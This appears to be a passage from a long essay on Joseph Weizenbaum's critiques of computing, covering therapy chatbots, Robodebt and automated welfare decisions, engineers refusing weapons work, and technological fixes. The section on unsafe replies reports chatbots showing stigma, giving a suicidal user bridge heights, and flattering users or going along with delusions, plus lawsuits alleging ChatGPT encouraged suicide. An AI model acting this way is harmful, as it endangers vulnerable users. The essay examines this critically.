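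John Greist, who worked with Selmi, had mixed results with a later program for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He told Psychiatric Times that patients improved at least as much as they would with medication, but substantially less than with the very best behaviour therapists. McCarthy could fairly have called this a success, because most patients do not have access to one of the very best therapists.

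Larger trials in ordinary conditions have been less encouraging. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody et al., 2015) followed 691 patients of family doctors in England. All received their doctor's usual care, and two groups were also each given access to a different therapy program. After four months, about half of the patients in each program group were still depressed, compared with 44 percent of those with usual care alone, so the programs brought no benefit. Fewer than one in five of the patients offered a program finished it. As with the maths tutor in Tennessee, people who were offered a program did not necessarily use it.

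Programs based on large language models may be easier to keep using, since they can respond to what a person writes. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of such a program, Therabot. A team at Dartmouth College built Therabot for mental health treatment and trained it on example conversations that the team had written. The 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

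After four weeks, Therabot users' depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale, compared with 2.6 points for people on the waiting list. The difference was slightly larger after eight weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. The effects were around 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological treatment. Users spent more than six hours with the program on average, and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

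The comparison with a waiting list may make these results look better than another comparison would. People on a waiting list know they are not yet being treated, whereas the Therabot users had attention, a daily reminder and a reason to expect improvement. The trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as a therapist or that the benefit would last for years.

The researchers also read the Therabot users' conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. This is close to what Buchanan wanted in 1976, when he wrote that a competent manager keeps the ability and willingness to override a program. But a clinic that treated Colby's several hundred patients an hour would have to pay a great many readers or leave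 most of the conversations unread.

### Unsafe replies, lawsuits and bans

Most people who tell a chatbot about their problems do so without supervision, often using an AI assistant not designed as a therapist. Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested both general AI assistants and chatbots designed for therapy. They described people with different conditions to the language models and asked questions such as whether the models would be willing to work closely with the person described. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression.

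The researchers also gave the programs messages that a therapist should recognise as warning signs. In one, the user has just lost a job and asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. A commercial therapy chatbot expressed sympathy and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. Human therapists given the same messages responded appropriately 93 percent of the time, and the programs did clearly worse. Some programs also went along with delusions, which Moore and colleagues attribute partly to sycophancy, an AI assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

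The models in this study are now old, and developers can train a newer one to recognise the question about bridges. The tendency to agree is harder to remove because users often like it. The study also tested single replies more than long conversations, so it provides little evidence of how often people come to harm. Its results do not contradict the Therabot trial, because a program can help most users and still respond dangerously to a few. A trial with 106 users is too small to measure rare but serious harm.

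Courts may now have to decide who is to blame for such disasters. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. As Tech Policy Press (October 2026) reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

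These allegations concern a general assistant and do not show that a supervised therapy program is harmful. They are also closer to McCarthy's thinking than to Weizenbaum's, because the states object that the product was less safe than the company said. That objection leaves open whether a safer product, honestly described, would be acceptable.

Illinois has gone further, and since August 2025 has prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some support, but may not let it communicate with clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a law the same year that bars companies from claiming their AI can provide mental health care. Utah's milder law requires mental health chatbots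 to disclose that they are not human and bars their suppliers from selling what users reveal about their health.

The Illinois law comes closest to what Weizenbaum wanted, since it applies even if a program works. It clearly covers a company that tests a chatbot on depressed patients and offers it as a treatment, but people in Illinois can still talk to a general assistant about their depression. Unless regulators also deal with that use, the ban could keep out the programs with the best evidence and leave people with ones that nobody has tested as therapy.

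### What would count as an answer to Weizenbaum?

McCarthy asked whether a program could cure people. The trials suggest a partial yes, since some programs can relieve symptoms in some people for at least a few weeks. If he and Weizenbaum had disagreed only about this, further trials that followed patients for longer and compared programs with human therapists could settle their disagreement.

Researchers could also test part of Weizenbaum's objection by asking patients, before and after treatment, how they see themselves, whether they feel responsible for their own lives, and how much they confide in other people. If patients treated by a program became more likely to describe themselves as defective mechanisms than patients treated by a person, he would have been right about the harm. If they did not, his claim that the harm "necessarily" follows would be false.

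The Therabot users' high opinion of their relationship with the program is a small piece of evidence that either side could use. People who feel that someone cares about them probably do not feel like objects. Weizenbaum would have replied that nobody cared about them, at least in those conversations, and that they had made the same mistake as ELIZA's users. This complaint differs from the one he made to McCarthy, and many people would probably find it more convincing. A therapy program could at least avoid outright deception by reminding users what it is, although Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was and still wanted privacy when she used it.

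No clinical trial can test Weizenbaum's claim about human culture. If therapy by machine gradually changed what everybody expects of a friend or a doctor, it would change the expectations of people in the comparison group too. His fear could be correct even if every patient in every trial got better. But a fear this hard to test is a weak reason to deny treatment to someone who is suffering now.

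Refusing to use programs as therapists can leave people without treatment, a problem Weizenbaum hardly mentioned in his reply to McCarthy. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If their only choice is between a fairly good program and nothing, it does not help them to object that a human therapist could offer more. Colby's argument from the shortage of therapists is as strong as it was in 1966.

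But a health service has more choices than a patient does. In Zimbabwe, which has very few psychiatrists, the Friendship Bench programme trains lay health workers, many of them older women, to hold counselling sessions on a bench outside a clinic. Chibanda and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Primary Care–Based Psychological Intervention on Symptoms of Common Mental Disorders in Zimbabwe*, tested it with 573 patients at 24 clinics. After six months, 14 percent of the patients offered the sessions had symptoms of depression, compared with 50 percent of those given an improved version of usual care.

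The Friendship Bench is a social invention in Weizenbaum's sense because it changes who may give therapy and keeps a human in the conversation. But training and supervising the counsellors takes time, and a person in distress tonight may not live near a bench. For a health ministry with a limited budget, a trial comparing a supervised chatbot with trained lay counsellors would be more useful than another comparison with a waiting list.

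## Who is responsible for what a computer decides, and what should its builders refuse?

If a therapist makes a serious mistake, the patient can demand an explanation and a licensing board can stop the therapist from practising. Weizenbaum's third claim was that computers break this link between a decision and a person who has to answer for it. He made the claim about military systems in the 1972 *Science* article. His remedy, developed over the next fourteen years, was for the people who build such systems to refuse some of the work.

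### Programs without authors

Weizenbaum thought some large programs could be understood. He praised the chemistry program Dendral and the applied mathematics program Mathlab because both rested on explicit theories. If a user thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer, and there is no programming error, then the user disagrees with the mathematics behind the answer and can argue about that.

Weizenbaum worried about the programs that governments and armed forces relied on, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam or ran war games in the Pentagon. He called them "enormous patchworks" of programming techniques, strung together until they worked. Teams wrote them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left or turned to other things by the time a system was in use. People therefore began to depend on a system at about the time nobody could explain it any more.

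Weizenbaum concluded that officials would make decisions by rules nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody could safely change those rules, because a substantial change to a system nobody understands will probably stop it from working. He pointed to the operating systems of some large computers, which no one liked but too many people needed. He later described the same indispensability in banks. He feared that each generation would hand larger systems of this kind to the next, whereas people who pass on knowledge also drop some of it and rethink the rest.

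Part of the argument came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1960 Wiener accepted that people could eventually understand any machine they built, but warned that they might need much longer than the machine needed to finish its task, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Weizenbaum added that staff turnover can make even a slow machine hard to understand.

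Rosenberg (1980) later made the idea more precise in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. She argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who needs to understand it and for what purpose. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg also counted the people who design, maintain and use a program as part of the system, so she did not expect tidier code to solve the problem.

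### "What the machine says"

Weizenbaum compared the officials who used these systems to a bomber pilot, who never sees the village or the burning children and does not feel responsible for them. He thought the effect on policymakers was more insidious, because they believe they are still asking and answering policy questions when they have left the answers to a technology they do not understand. He wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says".

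When Weizenbaum was a boy, his father used to settle matters by saying "it is written". But Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author, work out the author's values, and agree or disagree. The Pentagon's computer systems, he wrote, had "in a very real sense no authors", so nobody could argue with them in this way.

Weizenbaum's comparison supports a slightly different point from the one he intended. Scripture also had many writers, most of them unknown, working over several centuries. As a boy, he could disagree with it because he could read it. If being able to read the text is what matters, an official who publishes the rules a computer follows gives the public much of what Weizenbaum's father gave him, even if the committee that wrote the rules disbanded long ago.

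A hypothetical case shows how deferring to a machine lets someone avoid a moral question. An air force officer must choose which of several villages to bomb. Without a computer, he has to decide how much evidence makes a village a legitimate target and how many civilian deaths he would accept, and somebody can ask him to defend both decisions. If a program ranks the villages, it still contains both decisions, as numbers a programmer chose years ago, perhaps only to make the output look reasonable. The officer now has to decide only whether the program is reliable, and he can consider that technical question conscientiously without ever facing the moral one.

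Weizenbaum overstated his case when he wrote that there could then be "neither right nor wrong". People can condemn the bombing of a village without knowing the rules a program used to select it, and whoever orders the use of such a program is responsible for that order. He must have believed this, because later in the article he writes that the computer scientist is responsible for his actions "like everyone else". His claim makes more sense as a description of behaviour, namely that officials stop feeling responsible and other people find it hard to hold them responsible, and investigators can check whether this happens.

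### Robodebt

The Australian scheme now known as Robodebt is an unusually well-investigated case. The government began planning it in 2015 to automate the search for people who had been overpaid welfare. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and so produces a debt she does not owe. People in her position had to prove the mistake themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

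Between 2016 and 2019 the government used the unlawful scheme to recover more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Ground News' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*, which also mentions several suicides linked to it. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme, called it a "crude and cruel mechanism".

Robodebt must have seemed like Weizenbaum's authorless machine to the people who received its letters. It was no mystery inside the government, since anyone can understand the averaging in a minute. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, and on 11 March 2026 NACC (2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the Department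 of Social Services in 2015, while the Cabinet submission that led to Robodebt was being prepared. Withnell was a general manager in another department, and the Australian Computer Society reports in *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* that he already knew of 2014 advice raising legal problems with the plan. In 2017 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies.

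Responsibility had not disappeared, since investigators could name the people who had misled others and say when they had done it. The number of cases was also small enough for people to check. Fifteen minutes on each of 400,000 cases comes to 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 60 people. Proper checks would have taken longer, but a government that expected to recover hundreds of millions of dollars could have paid for many of them.

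What happened afterwards gives Weizenbaum's argument more support. NACC cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, who had been the responsible minister and later became prime minister. Ky Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that NACC attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. NACC referred nobody to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions made during its investigation. It had at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, an inspector found this decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

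The findings came more than ten years after Withnell misled his colleagues. Wiener had feared that criticism would arrive too late to matter, and here it did, although people and institutions caused the delay rather than a program that was hard to read.

### When the law changed and the system did not

A more recent Australian case fits the 1972 argument better. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that penalises job seekers who miss appointments or break other conditions of their benefits. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel payments. As iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports, nobody updated the system to reflect the change, and the error continued for more than two years.

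The Australian Computer Society's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* reports that 1,009 people had their benefits cancelled. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the agencies had acted "contrary to law" and wrote that automatic cancellation was likely to have a "profound, if not catastrophic" effect on such people. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* quotes both judgments. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* summarises the Ombudsman's report, *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*.

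The government also hired the consultancy Deloitte to check the system. Deloitte's review, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined software defects, oversight, and whether the system's rules could be traced back to law and policy. It found the system "increasingly unstable". Brookes reports in *‘Failure on top of failure’* that after six months Deloitte could not assure the government that the automated decisions were valid, and that the department had left serious defects unfixed for years.

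Much of this is what Weizenbaum predicted. Old rules stayed in use after the law they were supposed to carry out was no longer in force, and the people in charge could not vouch for what the system did. Parliament had even posed the moral question of whether this particular person ought to lose her income, but the system kept running without anyone having to answer it.

But the agencies eventually stopped the unlawful cancellations, so the system was not literally immune to change. The department has since accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*. Someone could have compared the program with the new law in 2022, so neglect seems to have contributed to the failure at least as much as complexity did.

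### Buchanan's competent manager

Buchanan accepted that computer programs were hard to understand and that managers had handed some of their responsibility to technology. He concluded that programs were more dangerous with poor managers than with competent ones, who understand the basis for a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override them. He also thought a program becomes less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. He wanted researchers to find out how a program could give managers enough information to accept responsibility for its output.

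Buchanan had good reason to think this possible. His group at Stanford was working on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections. A doctor could ask why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it had used. But MYCIN had only a few hundred rules, each written so that a doctor could read it, which made it closer to Dendral than to the Pentagon's patchwork programs.

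Robodebt is a difficult case for Buchanan because the managers did not lack understanding. A perfect explanation of the program's output would have been a clear account of an unlawful calculation. It would still have helped the people who received the letters, many of whom could have spotted the mistake at once. Buchanan thought mainly about what a program's manager should be able to learn from it, but the person affected by a decision often has a better reason to check it.

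The job seekers' case is easier for him, because a manager who met his standard would have noticed that the law had changed. But a manager willing to override the system can't do so in time if it cancels a payment before anyone sees the case, so somebody has to build a pause for review into the process. Rosenberg's point also applies here. An engineer who understood every line of the program would still have missed the error without knowing the new law.

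### Can anyone explain what an AI model does?

AI assistants make Buchanan's proposal harder to carry out. In his 1976 review, Lederberg foresaw programs that would grow instead of being written and would lack a full explanation. Developers train a large language model by letting a computer adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and no programmer chooses any of those numbers. The phrase "no authors" fits such a model better than it fit the Pentagon's systems, which programmers had written.

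Even experts who know how a program works in general may be unable to explain a particular output. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on decisions Weizenbaum did not want computers to make, such as those in law cases and battlefield planning, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move.

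Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these models. They can sometimes trace part of how a model reached a particular answer, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works.

So far, Weizenbaum has been right that people would depend on systems before they could fully explain them. But Buchanan's manager can do without a full explanation if he knows when to step in. Even a partial understanding of how a model works could help with that if it could be used to warn him of likely mistakes. The danger is that he would come to rely on the warnings as the Pentagon's officials relied on their programs, and defend a bad decision by saying he had received no warning.

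A person who loses a benefit also needs a reason that a court can test, which interpretability does not supply. A legislature could require a named official to give that reason, with the decision cancelled if the official cannot. This rule would be a social invention in Weizenbaum's sense, and it would work for a simple formula as well as for a neural network.

### Excuses for building weapons

In 1985 Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron to say "killing people" instead of "defense", because the softer word hides what the work is for. She then asked how people could go on building things they knew would be involved in killing, and he answered with the excuses he had heard.

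Weizenbaum rejected the view that science and technology advance by their own logic, whatever anyone wants. He called it "profoundly false" but comfortable, because it leads to the thought that "if I don't do it, someone else will". He said that, as an ethical principle, this would permit anything, even murder, since people will be murdered whether or not one does it oneself.

His reply shows that the excuse does not make the work right, but not that refusing does any good. An engineer who turns down a job on a missile may delay the work only until the company hires someone else, possibly someone with fewer scruples. But Weizenbaum thought that if concern among computer scientists were widespread and deep, computer development might be somewhat slower than it was.

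Weizenbaum argued that American scientists could foresee how their computer research would be used, because the military paid for most of it and was sure to adopt the results. Others say that tools are neutral and that a scientist cannot know how people will use them. Weizenbaum agreed that a helicopter can serve as a gunship or rescue someone from a mountain pass, and that one might be unable to predict which in an "abstract ideal society", but American scientists did not work in one.

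Weizenbaum overstated this when he said that atomic energy, rockets and lasers were all used primarily for military purposes, because by 1985 lasers were already reading compact discs and carrying telephone calls. His prediction about home computers shows that he was also unreliable at forecasting how people would use computers. Still, a researcher who takes money for a weapons project that the military has described in public cannot plead ignorance. Ignorance is a better excuse for someone doing basic research with no particular use in view.

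The last excuse is that military research has useful by-products. Weizenbaum's example was Teflon, which people often credit to the space programme, although a DuPont chemist discovered it in 1938. A member of his laboratory had suggested in print that the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme, might lead to television sets that changed channels by voice command. Weizenbaum replied that he thought most doctors, if asked to work on germ warfare because it would also produce antitoxins, would refuse and offer to work on antitoxins directly.

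This is his best reply, because it applies the order of inquiry he recommended for schools. Anyone who really wants the by-product should start from it. He may also have been right about most doctors, but a weapons programme doesn't need most of a profession. The United States ran a biological weapons programme from 1943 to 1969 and found enough scientists to staff it.

### What should a computer scientist refuse?

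In his 1972 article, Weizenbaum asked computer scientists to start with modesty. He argued that other people can judge computers only by what the profession and the press tell them, so computer scientists should not exaggerate and should make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear". He mentioned a programming error in September 1971 that had destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once, and warned that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles. He wanted computer scientists to limit the work they were willing to take on because such systems were so powerful.

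In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum named two kinds of work he would refuse, both quoted by Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education. The first is work whose "very contemplation ought to give rise to feelings of disgust" in civilised people, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. Weizenbaum also included any use of computers to replace respect, understanding and love between people, so he ruled out computer psychotherapy. The second is work that will obviously have irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. He made some allowance for this second kind if it met a pressing human need that could not easily be met in another way.

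Disgust has turned out to be a poor guide to what builders should refuse. Experiments that connected animals' brains to computers helped to produce implants that let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking about it. Protecting the animals would have been a serious reason for a rule against such experiments, but Weizenbaum would have needed to argue for that rule.

Speech recognition is a less clear-cut case. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum wrote that its chief sponsor, the Defense Department, saw it as a step towards "a fully automated battlefield", and that he expected large organisations to use it for snooping. The fear of snooping was reasonable, and Lederberg shared it. But speech recognition now also provides live captions for deaf people and lets people who cannot type dictate. Buchanan objected that almost anything interesting enough to be put to use in the next century would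 have unforeseeable side effects. The allowance for pressing needs only partly meets this objection, because researchers often discover which needs a technology meets only after they have built it.

Weizenbaum offered a simpler rule at a conference near Vienna in 1979. Fuchs-Kittowski, who led the working group on ethics there, records it as "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". It requires no theory about what machines can understand, and both Australian systems break it. A clerk who demanded money that people did not owe, or cut off their income without using the discretion the law required, would have acted wrongly even without a computer. The rule does not exclude computers from therapy, which people ought to do and which Weizenbaum wanted only people to do.

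"Not Without Us" (1986) made refusal a matter for the whole profession. Weizenbaum argued that nobody could develop the weapons that threatened mass murder without the willing help of computer professionals, and that the arms race could not continue if they withdrew it. This is a better answer to "someone else will do it" than his remark about murder, because a company can replace one engineer but not all of them.

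Refusal is hard to make effective because nearly everyone has to refuse, in rival countries as well as one's own. Weizenbaum tried to organise people. According to Fuchs-Kittowski, he helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the United States and a similar group in Germany, and he argued against the arms race at Humboldt University in East Berlin. Even so, neither superpower ran short of programmers. Proposals to pause AI development face the same problem, which is why many of them rely on governments.

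### Conscience without reasons

Weizenbaum offered his criteria as personal judgments, admitting that they had "no moral force except on myself". He wanted each person to have the courage to say no when an inner voice objected. Downes finds this the weaker part of an otherwise eloquent case. Buchanan put the problem well when he wrote that, since we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted".

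McCarthy had been harsher. Weizenbaum had written that anyone with a firm sense of self has no need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this sentence menacing, and he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it to a particular case. Weizenbaum was puzzled and replied that he meant the opposite, that nobody needs experts to tell them what is right.

That answers McCarthy but not Buchanan. If two engineers consult their consciences about the same missile, and one refuses to work on it while the other thinks it will deter a war, the public can't tell from their sincerity who is right. Someone may refuse a job without explaining why, but anyone who wants the work itself to stop has to give reasons that other people can examine. Weizenbaum's practice was better than his theory in this respect, because he usually did give reasons when he argued about weapons.

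Robodebt shows that written reasons can take years to have an effect. The legal advice of 2014 did not stop the scheme, but it later helped investigators compare what an official had known with what he had told his colleagues. If the lawyers had quietly refused to work on the proposal, they would have left much less evidence.

Buchanan recommended Wiener as a more constructive guide than Weizenbaum, because Wiener wanted to divide tasks sensibly between people and computers and did not want to stop research. But Wiener also refused to share some of his own work. In 1947 he published a letter refusing to give an aircraft company's researcher a copy of one of his wartime papers, because it would help with guided missiles. He wrote that he expected such missiles to kill civilians indiscriminately, and that he would not publish work that might help militarists do this. Because he gave his reasons,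 readers who believed the country needed the missiles could see which claims to dispute.

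## What is wrong with a fix that works?

When engineers refuse to build something, the people it would have helped also suffer. Weizenbaum seldom considered them, and the better a fix works, the harder this objection is for him to answer. He asked what a technological fix leaves in place and who keeps power because of it, but someone who is ill or hungry this week will first ask whether it helps. A reform that would remove the cause may take decades or never come, and the people who have to wait for it are usually the poorest, because those with money can often pay to avoid the problem.

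### Cholera at Bangaon

In 1971 millions of people fled the war in what is now Bangladesh, and cholera spread through the refugee camps across the Indian border. Cholera kills by draining the body of water and salts. Doctors normally replaced these through a drip into a vein, but the border town of Bangaon ran short of drips. Dilip Mahalanabis, who ran treatment there, had his team stir salt and glucose into drinking water and asked relatives to keep the patients drinking. Glucose helps the gut absorb salt, and water follows the salt. In 1973 he and his colleagues reported that 3.6 percent of more than 3,000 patients had died, compared with about 30 percent earlier in the outbreak. This was not a controlled trial, but such a large difference leaves little doubt that the drink saved lives.

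The drink was a technological fix because it did nothing about the war, the poverty or the dirty water. A doctor who had withheld it to keep up the pressure for clean water would have let hundreds of people die for the sake of a reform that no one in the camp could carry out.

Health workers taught millions of Bangladeshi mothers to mix the solution at home in the 1980s, and reform came later. Between 1990 and 2015, the share of the population without any toilet fell from about a third to around 1 percent. One country's history cannot show that fixes never delay reform, but a cheap treatment for diarrhoea did not stop Bangladesh from dealing with one of the main causes of the disease.

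### How much delay is a fix worth?

Weinberg admitted in 1966 that technological fixes often fail to address the underlying problem and create new ones. He defended them as a way to buy time for a society to change gradually instead of violently. Weizenbaum's question about the banks, "But in time for what?", is a good reply, because the time is only useful if someone uses it to make those changes.

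An invented example shows how much delay a fix can justify. Suppose a problem harms 1,000 people a year and a reform would end it in ten years. Without a fix, the problem harms 10,000 people before the reform arrives. With a fix that prevents 60 percent of the harm, it harms 400 people a year and takes 25 years to reach the same total. The fix does more good than harm if it delays the reform by less than 15 years. In general, if reform would otherwise take *T* years and the fix removes a share *r* of the harm, the fix does more good than harm if reform arrives in less than *T* / (1 − *r*) years.

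At Bangaon the drink prevented about 88 percent of the deaths. If clean water had been ten years away, the drink would have had to delay it by more than 70 years before the added deaths equaled the lives saved. For a fix that prevents only 5 percent of the harm, a delay of just over six months cancels the benefit. The most worrying fixes are therefore weak ones that people believe to be strong. This calculation leaves out the fix's own cost and Weizenbaum's other concern, which was who stays in charge.

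One of Weinberg's favourite examples, the cigarette filter, turned out to be a weak fix. According to Johnston, he argued that filters were obviously better than laws or health campaigns to persuade smokers to quit. But many smokers of filtered and "light" cigarettes drew harder or smoked more, and got little or no protection. Filters also gave worried smokers a reason not to quit. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in the early 2020s, and the social measures Weinberg wanted to bypass, such as taxes, smoking bans and health campaigns, accounted for most of that fall.

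### Nudges and the carbon tax

Filters fit Weizenbaum's avoidance claim, that having a fix makes people less likely to confront a problem's causes. Several teams have tested whether this happens more generally by offering some people an easy remedy, usually for climate change, and others none. None of these experiments concerns computers, so they test only the general psychology behind the claim.

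David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six such experiments in 2019. Their easy remedy was a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. It would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The hard remedy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Of those who could only accept or reject the tax, 70 percent accepted it. Of those who could also choose the nudge, only 55 percent supported the tax, although they could choose both.

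A repeat with 800 people gave less clear results. Support for the tax fell from 72 to 63 percent, and from 46 to 38 percent when the description stressed how much the tax would cost people. Either difference could have been due to chance. In the next experiment the drop was larger, from 45 to 26 percent. That experiment also included a nudge about pensions, which left support for the carbon tax at 44 percent. This suggests that people treated the green nudge as a substitute for the tax, and were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once.

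The order of the questions also affected support for the tax. When people decided on the tax first, 61 percent supported it, compared with 43 percent when they decided on the nudge first. Around 86 percent supported the nudge in either order. In another experiment, with 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, support for the tax was 76 percent when it came first and 59 percent when it came second.

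These results support Weizenbaum's advice to begin with the purpose and consider the instrument last. Asking about the easy remedy first considerably reduced support for the reform, but the reverse order did not reduce support for the easy remedy.

In the last experiment, the researchers told some people how little the nudge would do for total emissions. Support for the tax was 72 percent in this group, compared with 60 percent among people who considered the nudge without this information. In most of the experiments, people wrongly rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax. The researchers concluded that nudges offer false hope of a painless solution. This fits the calculation above, since people mistook a weak fix for a strong one.

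All of these decisions were hypothetical, and a policy that loses support in a survey may not lose a vote in a legislature. A nudge also differs somewhat from one of Weinberg's fixes, because it works by changing what people end up choosing.

Loewenstein had himself spent years promoting such remedies. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), he and the psychologist Nick Chater wrote that this had been a mistake. The "i-frame" treats a policy problem as a matter of individual behaviour, like how people play a game, while the "s-frame" looks at the system in which they act, like the rules of the game. Chater and Loewenstein write that individual remedies have had "disappointingly modest" results, and may do greater harm by drawing support away from changes to the system.

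Chater and Loewenstein also suspect that some companies like it this way. *The Clever Corporate Sleight of Hand That Keeps Individuals Guilty* describes how businesses encourage people to blame themselves for society's problems, for example through a campaign about personal carbon footprints that plays down the companies' own emissions. This goes beyond Weizenbaum's claim, because he described the buyers of computers as comfortable more often than scheming.

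### Later tests and null results

In *Costly Distractions*, Chater, Loewenstein, Hagmann and Yi-tsen Liao tested whether individual remedies and changes to the system compete for attention. People read about one or the other, in the areas of climate, money and health. Those who had read about individual remedies later proposed more individual remedies, held individuals more responsible and thought changes to the system less effective.

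Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, looked for this effect elsewhere. They asked 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia to rate ten climate policies. One group saw eight policies that asked individuals to change their lives and two government measures, another saw two and eight, and a third saw five of each. The mix made no difference to how strongly people supported government action, how much responsibility they gave the government, or whether they thought the two approaches conflicted.

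The researchers then ran a stricter test, in which about 620 members of the Australian public either rated eight energy policies, all of one kind, or took a science quiz. Again, the researchers found no clear effect on any of the main measures. In this last group, people who said they often encountered individual remedies in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy, but this is only a correlation.

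Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the countries differ, or because the American participants had to invent policies before giving their views. It may matter more that people in the 2019 experiments could adopt the easy remedy, while people in Iran and Australia only judged remedies that somebody else might adopt. Someone may still support a tax after reading about ten ways to save energy, but drop it when offered an easier policy to vote for.

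Research on climate engineering is closer to Weinberg's idea. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, without requiring anyone to burn less coal. Its critics make the same avoidance claim. They fear a "moral hazard", meaning that the prospect of geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, Merk and Wagner report testing it on about 340,000 Facebook users. Some saw ordinary climate messages, and others saw posts about reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. The researchers then measured whether people engaged with a large American environmental charity. Overall, the geoengineering posts led to about as much engagement as the ordinary ones. Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) reports that only extreme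 wording changed this. For example, conservatives engaged more with a post that called the technique "Big Oil's latest excuse".

Experiments with more at stake than a click have had similar results. In Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, 2,284 Americans could give real money to climate charities, and reading about solar geoengineering made no detectable difference to their donations. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* describes a game in which groups had to prevent a shared disaster by cutting emissions, and could also use geoengineering. The researchers found no moral hazard and, if anything, the opposite. A newer group experiment, quoted in Simmens's *New Moral hazard paper* (2026), also found little evidence of moral hazard.

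SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes one exception, which fits the results on nudges. In that study, support for other measures fell when the researchers presented solar geoengineering as a "great solution" that needed little else, but not when they described it neutrally, as an addition to emissions cuts with risks of its own.

The avoidance claim is therefore false as a general law about people. It is more plausible when people can choose a painless remedy over a painful one and overestimate what the painless one does. A school board that buys computers may be in this position, especially if the supplier wrote the description of what they do.

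But Weizenbaum mainly accused institutions, and SRM360 points out that individual attitudes reveal little about how companies and governments behave. A minister who cancels a reform may know that the fix is weak but find it convenient. Experiments with volunteers cannot detect this, so the most damaging version of Weizenbaum's claim remains largely untested.

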